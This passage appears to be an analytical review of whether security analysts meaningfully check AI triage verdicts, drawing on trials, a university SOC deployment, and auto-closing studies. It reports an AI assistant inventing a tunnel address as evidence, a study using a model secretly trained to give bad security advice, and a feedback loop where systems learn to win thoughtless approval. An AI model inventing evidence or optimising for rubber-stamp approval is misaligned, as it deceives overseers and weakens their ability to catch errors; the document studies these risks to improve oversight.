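The order of the emails is a more serious problem. The Aware group's malicious verdicts all came in the first five positions, when analysts were still learning where to find things and would have been slower. In the Control group, attacks could appear anywhere in the queue. Unfamiliarity with the task could therefore explain some or all of the extra time.

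Data from the Blind group could have resolved this, because its analysts saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts. If they were also slow on the first five, the order would explain the slowness. Bono planned to include a comparison with the Blind group in the behavioral analysis, but the published error rates and times by type of email cover only the Aware and Control groups.

Time spent is also an imperfect sign of effective checking. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied 48 reverse engineers, people who work out what a program does without its source code. Half were experts and half novices. Each analyzed two programs, one of them with help from a language model. The researchers planted no errors, but the models made some. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the model had suggested, even though they had spent more than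 three times as long as average on the relevant sections of code.

Basque and colleagues do not say how many false suggestions participants saw and rejected, so their study gives no acceptance rate to compare with Bono's. Misunderstandings of some kind were equally common with and without the AI, at ten reports out of 48 in each case. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also much weaker than current ones. Still, the three cases suggest that a long review is not necessarily a good one.

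### Why benign verdicts may have been more persuasive

If analysts did defer more to benign verdicts, the trial cannot show why, because they had read that benign verdicts were 95% correct and malicious ones only 80%. It is sensible to rely more on verdicts reported to be more accurate, and an analyst might defer just as much to malicious verdicts after reading that those were 95% correct.

The wrong malicious verdict also came earlier in the session, always within the first five emails. The wrong benign verdict came somewhere among the last 20, on average about half an hour in if the times are in minutes. By then the analyst had usually seen a run of benign verdicts that looked right, and may have been tired or in a hurry to finish.

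This also complicates the comparison with the Control group, which saw the same attacks at random points in the queue. Some of the 29-point effect could come from seeing an attack late, among emails that were nearly all harmless, rather than from the verdict on the screen. The number of attacks the Blind group missed would show how much, but the published results don't include it.

A cleaner experiment would shuffle the emails and vary the stated accuracy separately for each kind of verdict. The mixing of order and accuracy matters less for a team that uses Microsoft's agent much as Bono tested it, because its analysts would face the same combination. The results are harder to apply to a tool that presents alerts in order of arrival, or one whose malicious verdicts are more reliable than its other verdicts.

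### Few emails, one session and an interested author

The trial had 167 analysts but only 15 emails with wrong verdicts. About 11 Aware analysts saw each of the five harmless emails with a seeded malicious verdict, so one unusually deceptive email could have shifted the overall rate by several points. The p-values account for chance in which analysts took part, but apparently not for chance in which emails Bono had. Those emails all came from one company over an unstated period.

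The trial also covered only phishing reports. Most of what an analyst needs to judge an email is in the email and behind its links. A suspicious login takes more searching to check, which may discourage analysts from checking it. The trial did not measure how often they would accept a wrong verdict on that kind of alert.

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Bono attached wrong verdicts to emails that the agent had judged correctly, so the signs of an attack were clear enough for the AI to find. When the agent makes a real mistake, those signs are usually well hidden, and the analyst may miss them too. An explanation borrowed from another email is also likely to be vaguer than one the agent wrote for the email being reviewed. Both differences suggest that analysts would accept more than 46% of real wrong benign verdicts. However, the explanation for a real mistake may contain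 visible hesitation, which would help a careful reader.

The analysts worked for less than an hour with a tool that was new to them, on another company's email. In a SOC they would see the same agent's verdicts every day for months. A one-session trial cannot show whether they would check less after long experience of correct verdicts, or more after a single embarrassing miss.

Bono also excluded 13 analysts who scored below 40%, because this was worse than guessing, and reports that the exclusion did not change the overall findings. The rule removes some careless people but not rubber-stampers, since an Aware analyst who approved all 25 verdicts unread would have got 23 right. The Control group had more analysts with under a year in the job, who tended to catch more attacks, but by a rough calculation this difference in experience accounts for only about one of the 29 points.

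Microsoft sells the agent, and both of Bono's behavioral conclusions suit the existing practice of auto-closing emails the agent calls benign. Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and uses the benign results to argue that having analysts review those emails adds little. The author's interest in the outcome doesn't justify rejecting the error rates, which come from random assignment and a clearly described procedure, but it does make it more important to see the individual answers and the Blind group's results, which would let others test the interpretation.

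### Other studies of wrong advice

Very few other experiments have measured what security staff do with wrong AI advice, and most don't report how often staff accepted it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) comes close. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations, which the software explained in different ways. Participants were right 65% of the time when they saw only a confidence bar, 71% with a short written rationale, and 82% with a confidence bar and a rationale they could open.

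Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, which matters here because Microsoft's agent also gives its rationale in a short paragraph. However, Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, does not separate the alerts the AI got wrong from those it got right. Accuracy could therefore be higher because participants caught more of the AI's errors, accepted more of its correct advice, or both.

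People may be more critical when their task is to assess an AI's work than when it is to clear a queue. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to evaluate detection rules that language models had written. The experts found faulty logic in 12% of cases, considered the rules only partly ready for use, and remained skeptical of letting the models work alone. They knew their task was to look for faults, unlike analysts approving verdicts, who are mainly trying to get through the alerts.

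In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight threat reports each and varied whether the final recommendation was attributed to a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed more often when they thought it came from an AI, so an AI label does not always make people more compliant. Students with more security expertise tended to agree more with the recommendations. The researchers did not vary the quality of the advice, so their results show how willing the students were to agree, not how well they could spot a mistake.

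People outside security are easier to mislead, at least with advice about unfamiliar settings. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, had 15 ordinary users set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad security advice. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They were most suspicious of advice about encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they already knew. They generally accepted the suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once, because the reason given matched their own beliefs. Security analysts know far more, but a plausible reason could mislead them too when an alert concerns a system they do not know well.

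Evidence from a live SOC is more encouraging, though very limited. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a deployment in which analysts and an AI assistant reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In one, the assistant treated malware from a reference link as if it were on the company's machine, and the analyst caught the mistake. The other six were judgment calls. In all seven, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign, so no analyst reversed a benign verdict. This could be because the assistant's benign verdicts contained no clear mistakes or because nobody noticed them, and we can't tell which from a count of disagreements.

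SOC staff who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations. The study proposes an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while researchers would vary the reasoning, sources and confidence that the model displays. As of August 2026, the paper still listed this experiment as future work.

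## The view that analysts still judge for themselves

Many people who work in SOCs regard the approval step as a real decision. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* draws on interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organizations. Most of the practitioners wanted an analyst to verify an AI system's output before it takes effect, and they described this as standing practice. The argument for their view is that an analyst has knowledge of the organization that the software lacks, and has to answer for the ticket afterwards.

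Observed behavior partly supports the view. In the randomized phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts who saw a wrong "malicious" verdict rejected it. In a 2026 field study, analysts handling live alerts filed a different verdict from the AI's on a third of their tickets.

### What analysts know about their own network

One SOC manager in the interviews described a language model that kept flagging the organization's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information showing that these were scheduled. Another participant, who tests defenses by attacking them, said that a model cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real one without information about the environment it came from. An analyst who had tried AI triage found the models too generic for customers' particular systems.

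When analysts can choose how to use AI, they seem to want help with a decision they will make themselves. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of what they were looking at, and in 31% of the queries they asked what a command does. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, reports in *AI cybersecurity study* that they preferred evidence and context that would support their own decisions. But these analysts were asking a chatbot questions. Analysts with a queue of finished verdicts may behave differently, because they see an answer before they ask anything.

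Analysts' advantage in local knowledge may also shrink. About half of the interviewed practitioners blamed wrong outputs on missing context, and a team can supply some of that context. If it gives the AI the backup schedule, the false alarms about backups should stop. Few teams seemed to have got far with this at the time of the interviews, between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all the participants mentioned having the model look up the organization's own records before answering, but only one reported doing it.

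The backup example also shows only how local knowledge can reveal that suspicious activity is harmless. To stop an attack the AI has called benign, an analyst would need to know that something ordinary-looking is wrong, for instance that no backup was due that night. Analysts surely know such things sometimes, but the interviews include no example of an analyst using that knowledge to reverse a benign verdict.

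### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, by researchers from the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida, gives the fullest account of analysts working with AI drafts. During the 14-month study, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as junior analysts in a large university's SOC. Most of the other analysts were students too, working 10 to 20 hours a week alongside two full-time analysts and two managers.

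The researchers noticed that analysts spent most of their time on each ticket copying addresses from one system into another, and little of it deciding whether the alert mattered, so they built an AI assistant, the Companion, to do the lookups. It searches the logs, finds out which device and person an address belongs to, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them or close a ticket. For most of the deployment it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on one machine inside the SOC, so its drafts were probably weaker than a leading commercial model's.

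For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts whom the managers considered experienced. All had worked there for at least six months. The researchers told the analysts to treat its output as support for their own decisions and let them choose which tickets, if any, to use it on. Between April 29 and July 31, 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of these. The researchers then compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

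Analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text on 98 tickets (91%), but they kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). They usually either took the draft almost whole or wrote their own report. On 20 tickets they pasted in nearly the entire draft and changed only the recommendation, which suggests that copied text is weak evidence that an analyst accepted the Companion's decision.

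The analysts also added information of their own. On 51 tickets, the final report included at least one image that the Companion had not captured, so the analyst had probably opened another system to get it. On 12 tickets, the analyst filled in a device, a user or the contents of network traffic after the Companion's searches had found nothing.

### The Cloudflare tunnels

The clearest case of local knowledge involves a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that creates a "tunnel" to let outsiders reach a program on a private computer. By default, each tunnel's web address begins with four common words joined by hyphens, and a detection rule raises an alert when a machine on the network connects to such an address. Attackers use the tunnels to control machines they have broken into, and the alert text names one group that does so.

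The Companion labeled many of these alerts uncertain, which was reasonable given the information it had. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on the university network and often set up tunnels. They closed 15 of the uncertain tunnel alerts as benign.

This is a strong example of analysts adding something the software lacked, but knowing that most tunnels belong to students does not tell an analyst whether a particular one does. An analyst who closed every tunnel alert for that reason would be right nearly every time but would also close the alert about a real attacker. This has the same fault as rubber-stamping, even though the analyst overruled the AI. The Companion's searches covered the device and its owner, so analysts often had a way to tell a student's laptop from an office server, but the published counts do not show how often they used it. At least one analyst, instead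 of dismissing a tunnel alert, told the Companion to change its report to recommend blocking the service.

Another analyst gave the Companion a broader piece of local knowledge, that no address ending in the university's own domain is malicious. The rule is useful for cutting false alarms, but an attacker who takes over a university machine would have such an address.

A tunnel alert also produced the study's best example of an analyst catching a mistake. The Companion's draft listed a tunnel address as suspicious, although the address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The model had made it up, following the format the alert described. Nothing in the draft distinguished the address from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where it had come from.

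The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but they recorded only one ticket, presumably this one, on which an analyst asked the Companion to explain its method or source, and six on which an analyst demanded raw evidence. Analysts sent the Companion a message after the opening request on just 17 of the 108 tickets, and some of those messages only asked for a different format. Analysts can check a draft without messaging the Companion, as the 51 reports with extra images suggest. The researchers, who had the full search logs, also recorded no other invented evidence. But most wrong verdicts do not involve an invented fact, so we can infer little from this about how many wrong verdicts analysts accepted.

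### Which verdicts the analysts changed

The 67% agreement rate is weaker evidence that analysts think for themselves than it first appears. The table splits the tickets by the verdict in the draft to show why, with some cells calculated from the published totals.

| Companion's verdict | Drafts | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Proposed action removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
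| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 28 were on tickets the Companion had not labeled benign or malicious. Settling an undecided ticket is a real and useful decision, but it differs from telling the AI that it is wrong. When the Companion did label a ticket benign or malicious, analysts filed the same verdict on 60 of 68 tickets, or 88%.

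The analysts judged recommendations more independently than the 69% figure suggests. The 38 benign drafts proposed no action, so the analysts had nothing to remove from them. They removed the proposed action from 34 of the other 70 drafts, almost half. In two of those 34 cases, they did so because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

When analysts changed the Companion's verdict, they made it less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two, both of which the Companion had called uncertain. They never added an action that it had not recommended. Five of the seven reversals from malicious to benign depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a malicious pattern. In four, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so a wrong decision would probably have done little harm.

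The study is therefore good evidence that experienced analysts challenge false alarms. But they accepted all 38 benign verdicts, so the study offers almost no evidence that they catch attacks the AI has dismissed, which is the more important job of an approval step.

Those verdicts may well have been right, since analysts may have brought the Companion tickets they expected it to handle well. If one benign draft in a hundred missed an attack, a set of 38 would include such a draft only about a third of the time, so the analysts may never have seen a wrong benign verdict. Nobody investigated the tickets independently. The researchers point out that the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before deciding and so cannot judge its accuracy. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets so that the errors that got through can be counted.

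The researchers counted 26 tickets on which the analyst deleted the Companion's stated doubt and filed a benign verdict. Deleting the doubt made the report more accurate when the analyst knew the answer, but when the analyst was guessing, the report presented an open question as settled, and later readers will see no sign of the doubt.

A majority of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* thought that AI should lean toward false alarms and leave people to weed them out. The Companion worked somewhat like this, since it labeled 70 of the 108 alerts uncertain or malicious. This arrangement uses analysts' knowledge well if the AI rarely calls an attack benign, but it does not show what analysts would do when the AI makes that mistake.

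### Drafts that are easy to check

The researchers answer the suspicion that analysts were simply copying by pointing out that hardly anyone would use the Companion at first. Analysts worked only three tickets with it in the first four weeks. It reported its lookup results as text, and analysts would not accept the text even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand.

On May 28 the researchers added separate software that opened each page the Companion looked up and took a screenshot of it for the report. The Companion's language model could invent a reputation service's findings, but it could not fake the screenshots because it produced only text. Use then rose steeply, and over the last four weeks analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through the Companion. The median share of draft text kept in the final report rose from 50% to 97%, though the earlier figure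 comes from only three tickets.

This order of events counts against the idea that analysts accept whatever appears on the screen. They were reluctant to rely on the drafts until checking them became easy. Their rising reliance may have been a sensible response to better evidence, though researchers elsewhere often treat such a rise as a warning sign.

A screenshot proves only that a lookup happened and what it returned. The analyst caught the Companion's mistake about the malware in a reference link, but the Companion had looked up real malware, so an authentic screenshot of the page could have accompanied its wrong conclusion.

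For a benign verdict, the key evidence is often a screenshot of a search that found nothing, which doesn't show whether the AI searched in the right place. One analyst told the Companion that a screenshot showed no results because the query had covered only one kind of log. An approval step needs this kind of check, and the example is the most encouraging detail in the study, but the researchers recorded only three messages in which an analyst disputed a fact or diagnosed a faulty search.

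Clear evidence can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. An engineer in the interview study had seen language models support wrong conclusions with reasoning that looked sound, and doubted that explanations would keep analysts from relying too much on the models.

The analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. On the 55 tickets where they used instructions they had written, they kept a median of 98% of the draft text, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Telling the software how to investigate already takes some judgment, so copying the result is less passive than it looks. But analysts may also check a draft less closely when it is in their own format, and the study cannot separate these effects. Toward the end of the study, one analyst said they did not work tickets without the Companion.

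### Does responsibility make people check?

An analyst's name goes on the closed ticket regardless of what the AI wrote. The South Florida researchers argue that this makes analysts unlikely to accept an AI's output without verifying it. The argument is plausible, and it would apply even to analysts with no special knowledge of the network.

Practitioners are less certain. A security chief in the interview study asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for an AI's mistake. Participants also said that one cause of over-reliance is that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. One manager predicted that people who find the AI reliable will skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the AI is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify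 the AI's output.

Experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias come from outside security. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tried to create that feeling in professional pilots, but making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That could mean that a sense of responsibility makes people careful, or that careful people tend to feel responsible. If the second explanation is right, requiring analysts to sign off on verdicts would not make them more careful.

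The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had not been there. Analysts might do the same, so their written justifications do not prove that they examined the evidence.

A more recent experiment is closer to approving AI verdicts. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, nearly all students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant. For each job, the researchers had planted three errors in the ratings, which participants could discover only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

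Some participants received basic instructions. Others also learned that the system could make errors. A third group read that they were legally obliged to verify the ratings, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The third group reported feeling more responsible but did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. In the first task, its members opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 for those with basic instructions and 15.2 for those warned about errors. The groups were small, and the results are compatible with responsibility having an effect anywhere from about four fewer pages to eight more. All three groups chose about equally well, perhaps because the task was easy.

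One explanation, which Kupfer and colleagues suggest based on earlier research, is that people perform better when they are held accountable for how they decide, but not when they are held accountable only for the outcome. The evidence is mixed, because they also cite an earlier flight simulation in which people checked more when they knew in advance that they were responsible for their overall performance. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment due to run until December 2027, tests whether accountability for an AI's errors changes how far people rely on its forecasts.

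If the distinction holds, signing a ticket is probably the less effective kind of accountability. The analyst has to explain the decision only if an intrusion later comes to light, which doesn't happen with most closed tickets. Having a supervisor regularly ask analysts to show how they reached a few of their decisions would be closer to the kind that seems to help.

Responsibility can even discourage people from disagreeing with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. They considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. In later work by the same team, mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow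 lowers medical liability perception* (2026) and another account from Penn State. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you."

Security analysts may have to answer to their managers after a breach. An analyst who wrongly overrules a malicious verdict has ignored a written warning, while one who approves a wrong benign verdict can at least point out that the AI reached the same verdict. A cautious analyst would therefore have a reason to approve the AI's verdict whether it is malicious or benign.

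The South Florida analysts overruled the Companion anyway, but they had less to fear from doing so. The SOC had not officially adopted the tool, and only the research team could see its logs, so managers could not look up which drafts an analyst had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that analysts used the unofficial tool at their own risk, which would naturally make them cautious, and that their trust in it might change if management approved it.

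## The view that approval adds little, and two proposed replacements

Critics of routine approval disagree about what should replace it. Some would drop the approval step for benign verdicts and let those alerts close. Others would keep people in the decision but redesign their work, because they think clicking through finished verdicts gradually makes people worse at judging them. Both groups can cite the phishing trial, in which analysts accepted 46% of the wrong benign verdicts.

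### Microsoft's case for closing benign alerts

Microsoft automatically closes reported emails that its agent classifies as harmless, a practice Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. Bono argues that analysts mostly agree with benign verdicts anyway, so their review changes little and takes time they could spend on attacks.

The trial's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. The analysts judged all 25 emails, but Bono assumed the protocol when calculating this figure and counted only their work on the emails the agent had called malicious. Bono made the same calculation for the Blind group, which had the agent's ordering but not its verdicts, and attributed 83% of the gain to the protocol and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

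Much of the gain follows from how few of the reported emails were attacks. Attacks made up 11.8% of them, so an analyst who works through all the emails opens about eight and a half for each attack. If the agent makes no mistakes, an analyst who sees only its malicious verdicts opens only one per attack. The gain shrinks when attacks are more common or the agent is less accurate. In the table, an accuracy of 80% means the agent catches 80% of attacks and 80% of its malicious verdicts are right.

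| Attacks among reported emails | Agent accuracy | Attacks found per minute, compared with no AI | Share of gain from the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The agent made no mistakes on Bono's 93 sampled emails, but Bono writes that Microsoft measures a catch rate close to 80% on large samples. An agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 in this sample about one time in twelve. The second row is therefore probably the most realistic, and its fivefold gain is still large.

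With the 80% agent, analysts working under the protocol would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. After adjusting for experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the productivity gain comes without any loss of protection. The data don't support a conclusion that firm, because the adjusted result is compatible with a drop of about 15 percentage points.

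A team deciding whether to abolish approval also needs to compare auto-closing with having analysts review every verdict with the AI's help. At the trial's published rates, those analysts would catch 81% of attacks, about 11 percentage points more than auto-closing would.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the time it saves. The next table applies the trial's rates for the 80% agent to 1,000 reported emails, of which 118 are attacks. It treats Bono's times per email as minutes.

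| Emails reviewed | Number | Analyst hours | Attacks found | Minutes per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the agent calls malicious | 118 | 5.5 | 83 | 4 |
| Those the agent calls benign | 882 | 26.5 | 13 | 122 |

Reviewing the benign emails takes almost five times as long and finds about a sixth as many attacks. A manager with too few analysts could reasonably decide that two hours is too long to spend finding one phishing email, particularly one that an employee has already recognized as suspicious.

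Attacks are much rarer in most alert queues than in a phishing queue. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks. An analyst there who spent one minute on each alert would need about 21 eight-hour shifts to reach one attack.

Some designers of triage software consider this wasted effort the main problem. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a triage agent trained by rewards and penalties, states: "Security operation centers bleed money not from missed attacks, but from wasted human attention." That may be true in an ordinary month, but one serious breach could cost more than the wasted attention. The agent escalates only the alerts that pass a strict confidence threshold and archives the rest for "optional human review".

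### Error rates of auto-closing

The best published figures from a working SOC come from Sophos, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system that processed about 3.1 million alerts there in six months. AACT, which is not a language model, estimates the chance that analysts would open an investigation into a new alert, based on how they handled similar alerts over the past day, week and month. If the chance is low enough, it closes the alert.

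AACT closed 61% of the alerts. To measure its mistakes, Sophos diverted a sample of the alerts AACT was about to close and had analysts judge them. The false negative rate was 1.36%. That term normally means the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closes. Turcotte and colleagues say the rate amounts to less than one wrong closure per customer per week.

About 13% of the alerts in the main data set led to an investigation. If the same share did among the 3.1 million alerts from all customers, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts in six months.

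Most of these closures apparently did little harm. In all but two cases, the same security event raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Both exceptions arose because AACT had learned from alerts that analysts mislabeled. More than two events could have been missed, since Sophos can count only the events that somebody discovers.

AACT's error rate may not apply to a language model, which is used to assess the evidence directly instead of predicting what analysts would do. But the lowest error rates in tests of language models are only slightly higher. AIDA, the design with a drafter, a challenger and a judge, dismissed 3.1% of attack alerts. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate security incidents, missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%.

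*SIR-Bench* also cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts under time pressure detect 85–90% of real attacks. If so, this agent would miss fewer attacks than the people whose approval it replaced. The comparison is loose because those analysts did not judge the same 475 cases.

Other systems do much worse. In Canale's simulation, language models that were free to close any alert left 31–44% of the detected attacks with no open alert. A team therefore can't justify auto-closing in general by citing AACT or AIDA, and needs to know its own system's error rate on its own alerts.

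### Mistakes that repeat

A low average error rate can hide a type of attack whose alerts the AI repeatedly closes by mistake. The *SIR-Bench* agent missed 0.7% of brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries many passwords, but 6% of attacks involving misconfigured systems. Canale trained a small model that wrongly closed 11% of alerts for attack types in its training data and 36% for types missing from it. Further training reduced these rates to 2% and 13%.

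The tests by Tsegai and colleagues show a similar pattern. All five common designs dismissed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Twenty of the 26 came from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, although those scans produced only 42% of the attack alerts.

Repeated mistakes weaken the reassurance that Sophos takes from other alerts. Suppose an attack raises three alerts and the AI wrongly closes 3% of attack alerts. If the mistakes are independent, it closes all three about once in 37,000 attacks. If whatever causes one mistake also causes the other two, it closes all three in 3% of attacks, more than a thousand times as often. Real systems fall between these two cases, and an attacker who finds a method that works will probably use it again.

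An analyst who reviews benign verdicts might notice such a pattern and correct it, but with auto-closing, nobody is assigned to look. Maintainers of detection rules make a similar decision when they receive too many false alarms and add an exclusion, which makes a rule ignore, say, a particular backup program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to these exclusions by tracing nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules.

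Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only defense against a technique. An attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name just by choosing a suitable filename.

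These exclusions are human edits to shared rules, so they don't measure how often an AI closes the wrong alert. But they suggest that a mistaken closure policy might last a long time, because someone flooded with false alarms has an immediate reason to silence them, while nobody has a similar reason to check later whether the exclusion is still safe.

### Auditing a sample of closures

Supporters of auto-closing have a good answer, which is to keep auditing a random sample of closures, as Sophos does. The idea goes back to at least 2006, when *APHRODITE*, a paper on reducing false alarms, described an earlier system, ALAC, that regularly passed randomly chosen alerts to an analyst instead of processing them itself.

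Sophos's version is meant to find repeated mistakes. It samples equally from each category of alert so that common types do not crowd out rare ones. The sample also supplies new training data. Turcotte and colleagues do not train AACT on alerts it closed itself, because it would then learn from its own decisions. Even a system that replaces most human triage therefore needs a steady supply of human judgments.

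An audit works only if the auditors judge independently. If they see the AI's verdict first and accept wrong ones as often as the analysts in the phishing trial did, they will find only about half of the wrong closures. The team will then think its system makes about half as many wrong closures as it does. Sophos shows analysts a threat score beside each alert, and a low score on a sampled alert could also lead auditors to miss a wrong closure. Hiding the verdict until the auditor has answered would avoid this.

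Software can also do some of the checking, but a model reviewing its own work can introduce more errors than it fixes. In one design that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the model's review of its own verdicts corrected 16 wrong verdicts and changed 79 correct ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. AIDA's separate judge corrected 31 proposed verdicts and made no correct ones wrong.

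A team could also run several designs and close an alert only when all of them classify it as benign. With the five common designs, this would have missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with 91 for the best design alone. Analysts would also have received 143 harmless alerts.

### How approving can wear down the approver

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," and they want to repair the human role instead of shrinking it. Their position paper is about AI agents in general, and many of its examples come from programmers who supervise coding agents.

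Proponents of this view reason that catching an AI's mistakes takes attention, skill at the underlying task, and a grasp of the current situation. People who mostly approve finished work get less practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing. They also tire of approval requests and begin to approve by habit. As a result, they are badly prepared to notice a serious mistake.

The argument comes from work by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As an automated system takes over more of the work, its operator is left with the job of stepping in when it fails, but loses the skill and awareness needed to do so.

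In a SOC, this would matter most for junior analysts, who learn what normal activity looks like by investigating ordinary alerts. If they only approve verdicts, the team may later lack senior analysts who can tell when the AI is wrong. Auto-closing alerts could make this worse, since analysts would get no practice on those alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a tired person approves a plan because its summary reads well, and the developers count the approval as a success when they train the next version. The system gets better at producing summaries that people approve without much thought. The two events that AACT missed show part of this loop in a real SOC, because the analysts' wrong labels fed into later automated decisions, but they do not show that AACT learned to persuade anyone.

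The evidence that oversight harms the people doing it comes mostly from outside security. Mitchell and colleagues cite complaints from programmers, research on automation in other fields, and an early study finding weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether SOC analysts get worse at triage after months of approving verdicts. The argument is plausible and the mechanism is well known, but the size of the effect in a SOC is unknown.

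In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) review 48 articles on automation in security operations centers. They warn that analysts who rely too heavily on automation stop looking for information that could confirm or contradict it. In a companion article, *Humans and Automation* (2024), they write that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts.

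They respond with design requirements. An automated tool should examine each alert together with the alerts around it, and show which business processes a threat would affect. It should explain its recommendation and show the options it rejected. Analysts should know how reliable the tool has been over time and how confident it is about the current alert.

These are sensible requirements, but Tilbury and Flowerday derived them from the literature and did not test them on analysts. The phishing trial gives some reason for doubt, because its analysts had an accuracy figure and an explanation for every verdict and still often accepted wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues also note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

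### False assurance

A weak approval step can do harm even when the analyst's click changes nothing, because other people rely on the approval. A manager who sees that an analyst approved every closure assumes somebody checked the evidence, and a customer or regulator may assume the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people will have to "certify actions whose consequences they cannot anticipate."

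Suppose a manager believes that analysts catch nine in ten wrong benign verdicts, when they catch about half. In the example of 1,000 emails, the agent wrongly calls 24 attacks benign. The manager expects two or three of them to get past the analysts, but 11 do. The mistaken belief could also lead the manager to buy a less accurate AI or cancel a later check, so the team might be safer if it had no approval step and understood the risk correctly.

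The arrangement also harms the analyst. After a breach, the signed ticket makes the decision look like the analyst's own, even if the queue left only seconds to make it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, while developers and employers give them little of what they need to do it well.

Auto-closing has an advantage here, because the ticket shows that software closed the alert. But it can also give false assurance. An archive for "optional human review" sounds like a safeguard but protects nobody if analysts never open it. The same is true of an audit whose results nobody acts on.

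Approval is useful despite the charge of false assurance, because analysts in the trial rejected 54% of the wrong benign verdicts. The assurance becomes false when a team claims that its analysts catch more wrong verdicts than they do.

### What more careful review would cost

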